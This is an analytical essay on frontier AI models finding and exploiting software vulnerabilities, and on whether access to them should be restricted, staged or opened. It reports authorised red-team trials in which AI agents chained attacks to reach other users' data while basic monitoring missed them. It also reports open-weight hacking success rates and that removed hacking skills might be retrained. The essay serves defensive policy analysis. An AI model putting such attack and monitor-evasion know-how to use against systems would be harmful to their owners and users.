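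The trial used £13,000 worth of tokens, about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time spent checking the results, which may well have cost more. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC as saying that government teams were finding flaws that would have taken "weeks or months to find".

The AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise on a copy of its own research platform, with the same defences but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information they shouldn't see. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that several models found critical flaws nobody had noticed, which the institute then fixed. One attack combined five steps to reach other users' data, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A model found it for less than £150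 in tokens, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000.

The institute also learned that a basic alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it. A company that has never had a capable agent attack its network can't easily find out how well its own alerting works.

Neither exercise shows that attackers would have found the same flaws. Better evidence comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into popular software. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had helped find, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The contestants may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that several were relying on that flaw. If so, people outside Mozilla already knew how to exploit it, and finding and patching it stopped a working attack.

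A software maker can repair a flaw once for all its users, while an attacker has to exploit it against one victim after another. The same AI model could therefore help defenders more than attackers, but only if someone makes the repair and users install it.

### Fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. On 2 November they were:

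| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. Not all of those reports were of confirmed findings, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. It had sent maintainers checked reports for only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings. Some of the rest duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. It therefore holds a list of unreported flaws that attackers would want to steal.

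The totals also make the findings look more serious than they are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

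Anthropic may be undercounting patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But the dashboard's count rose from 421 in September to 629 in early November, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years. Some will turn out to be false alarms, and the pace may improve, but giving more people the ability to search the same projects would mostly add to the backlog. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

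Organisations that search their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies repairing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers to do it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that users of the company's scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed by June. It also reports 500,000 fixes based on an automatic check.

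The benefit of access depends heavily on who gets it. A bank with its own programmers can act on a finding the same week, while an outside researcher with the same model can only send another report. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to help volunteer maintainers by paying security researchers to check the flaws and repairs before the maintainers see them. Its first five-day effort found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

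### Do defenders need the strongest model?

If a public model finds nearly as much as a restricted one, withholding the restricted one costs defenders little. The evidence on this conflicts.

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. Its staff may also have had better tools or spent more effort the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many leading and slightly weaker models scanned code about equally well if people set up the work properly. At the AI Security Institute, every model found flaws worth fixing. Schneier thinks Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws.

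The strongest models may matter more for some jobs than for others, which would help reconcile these results. Older models seem good enough to find many ordinary flaws in source code. Stronger models help more with combining several flaws into an attack, which defenders may need to do to learn which flaws are urgent. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview far outperformed the public models.

Filters hold some defenders back more than lack of access to the best model does. Hugging Face successfully investigated its break-in with a model several months behind the leading ones, because that model did not refuse the requests. A developer could remove much of the burden its restrictions place on defenders by letting verified investigators use its models to analyse attacks, without giving them its best tool for carrying attacks out.

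### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a closed model delays attackers only until they can get something similar elsewhere. The AI Security Institute estimates this delay by testing an open-weight model, finding a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates:

| Open-weight model | Type of test | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
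| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

In July, AISI estimated the overall gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than single-skill tasks. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

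In July, nobody knew whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that month, did not match it. CAISI reported that in joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a test called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It failed to exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run an attacker's code, while the leading models exploited 20 on average.

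Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. Moonshot offered the model through its own service in October but didn't publish the parameters until November, so anyone who wanted to run it privately had to wait until about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

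Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither got through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. With so few attempts, either model could be considerably better than the other. As in earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

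Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker could afford a great many failures at that price.

Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous by removing hacking data before releasing the parameters, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's account of how it measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, and calls the account unusually frank for a product launch. The British results don't show how well this worked, because taking over a network also takes other skills. But Kimi still matched Mythos 5 in those tests, and users can try to restore the missing skills with further training.

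Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The institute's estimate of a gap of 4 to 7 months implies the same year. GPT-6 Astra, which took over Zero Energy, came out in September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

That forecast is based on only a few comparisons, and the gap could change. Limits on access might lengthen the gap by making it harder for rivals to train on a closed model's answers. Some attackers already face a delay shorter than the gap because they can use a stolen account instead of waiting.

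### Do organisations patch in time?

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Across about 13,000 organisations, only 26% of flaws on the US government's list of those already used in attacks had been fully fixed, down from 38%. The median presumably covers only flaws that organisations fully fixed, since most on the list were not.

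These figures predate the surge in flaws found by AI, so organisations were already falling behind on patching when Mythos Preview arrived. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, and that organisations had 50% more critical flaws to patch than in the previous year.

The 43 days needed to install a patch fit within a five-month head start, but defenders must first find the flaw and write the patch. Anthropic found in May that writing a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, so writing and installing one takes about 57 days. That leaves roughly 93 of the 150 or so days for getting access to the model, searching the code and checking the results. Anthropic invited its second group of Glasswing partners about two months after the first. A company that joined two months into a five-month head start would have about a month for the search and the checks.

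Even that is optimistic, because it uses typical times only for flaws that somebody fixed, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in November. The head start is long enough for a well-staffed company to fix its own most serious problems, but far too short for the whole software industry to clear its backlog.

Restricting the best models also does little about flaws that are already public, so the head start it gives defenders matters mainly for flaws that nobody has found yet. In May 2025, the NCSC warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is therefore exposed for weeks to attackers using older models, or no AI at all.

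### Restrict, stage or open widely

People in the debate over access mostly agree that defenders need these models, but they disagree about whether the head start over attackers justifies the harm to defenders who are left out.

| Position | Who has taken it | Main argument | What would most weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Anthropic in spring 2026, as a temporary step; the US government, for foreign users of Mythos | Safeguards are too weak for a public release, so the most important software should be repaired first | Defenders fix little before open-weight models catch up |
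| Stage by trust | OpenAI; Anthropic's later verification scheme | Access should widen as users prove who they are and developers add safeguards | Approved users often misuse or lose their access, or approval comes too late to help |
| Open widely | Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue; Moonshot in practice | Attackers will get these abilities anyway, and every defender needs them | Successful attacks rise faster than repairs after a capable open-weight release |

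Restricting access made the most sense when almost nobody had a comparable model. In May, Anthropic said no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It planned a general release once it had better safeguards.

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin. This limit is harder to defend as a way to protect software. Many programs that American companies rely on have maintainers abroad, so an order like this can leave flaws unfixed on American computers too.

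**Staged access** is meant to keep the head start while sharing it with more defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argued that these abilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In a separate plan published that month, OpenAI predicted that the abilities would not stay with a few American companies for long. By August, OpenAI was saying that too many defenders still lacked access. OpenAI sells the models, so it gains from every approval, but approvals have not kept up with the need.

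**Opening access widely** has become easier to justify as the gap has narrowed. After the July attack, Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company, Hugging Face, distributes open models and so has a commercial interest in broad access, but its own investigation is a good example of what it is arguing for. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and thinks open-weight models have advanced so far that the whole debate about Mythos no longer matters. Uren was writing about a call to prepare from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

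"Moot" is too strong, because five months is useful to a company that can repair its own code. Opening a model gives up that time for good, because the developer can't recall published parameters as it could withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards. The AI Security Institute takes none of the three positions. It lists benefits of open-weight models, including private use and some kinds of safety research, and says that no current approach guarantees safety.

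The answer depends most on what share of serious flaws defenders repair, and users patch, before a similar open-weight model appears. If the share is high, even a short head start prevents many attacks, and developers should give that head start to the maintainers of the most widely used software. If it is low, restricting access mostly postpones the attacks, and developers would do more good by paying for repairs and letting more organisations search their own code.

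Nobody has published what share of the flaws that defenders found with Mythos models is still open on live systems. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone installs it, and Verizon's data are too old. Researchers could measure the share as of November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were released, by checking how many of the flaws found by then were still open.
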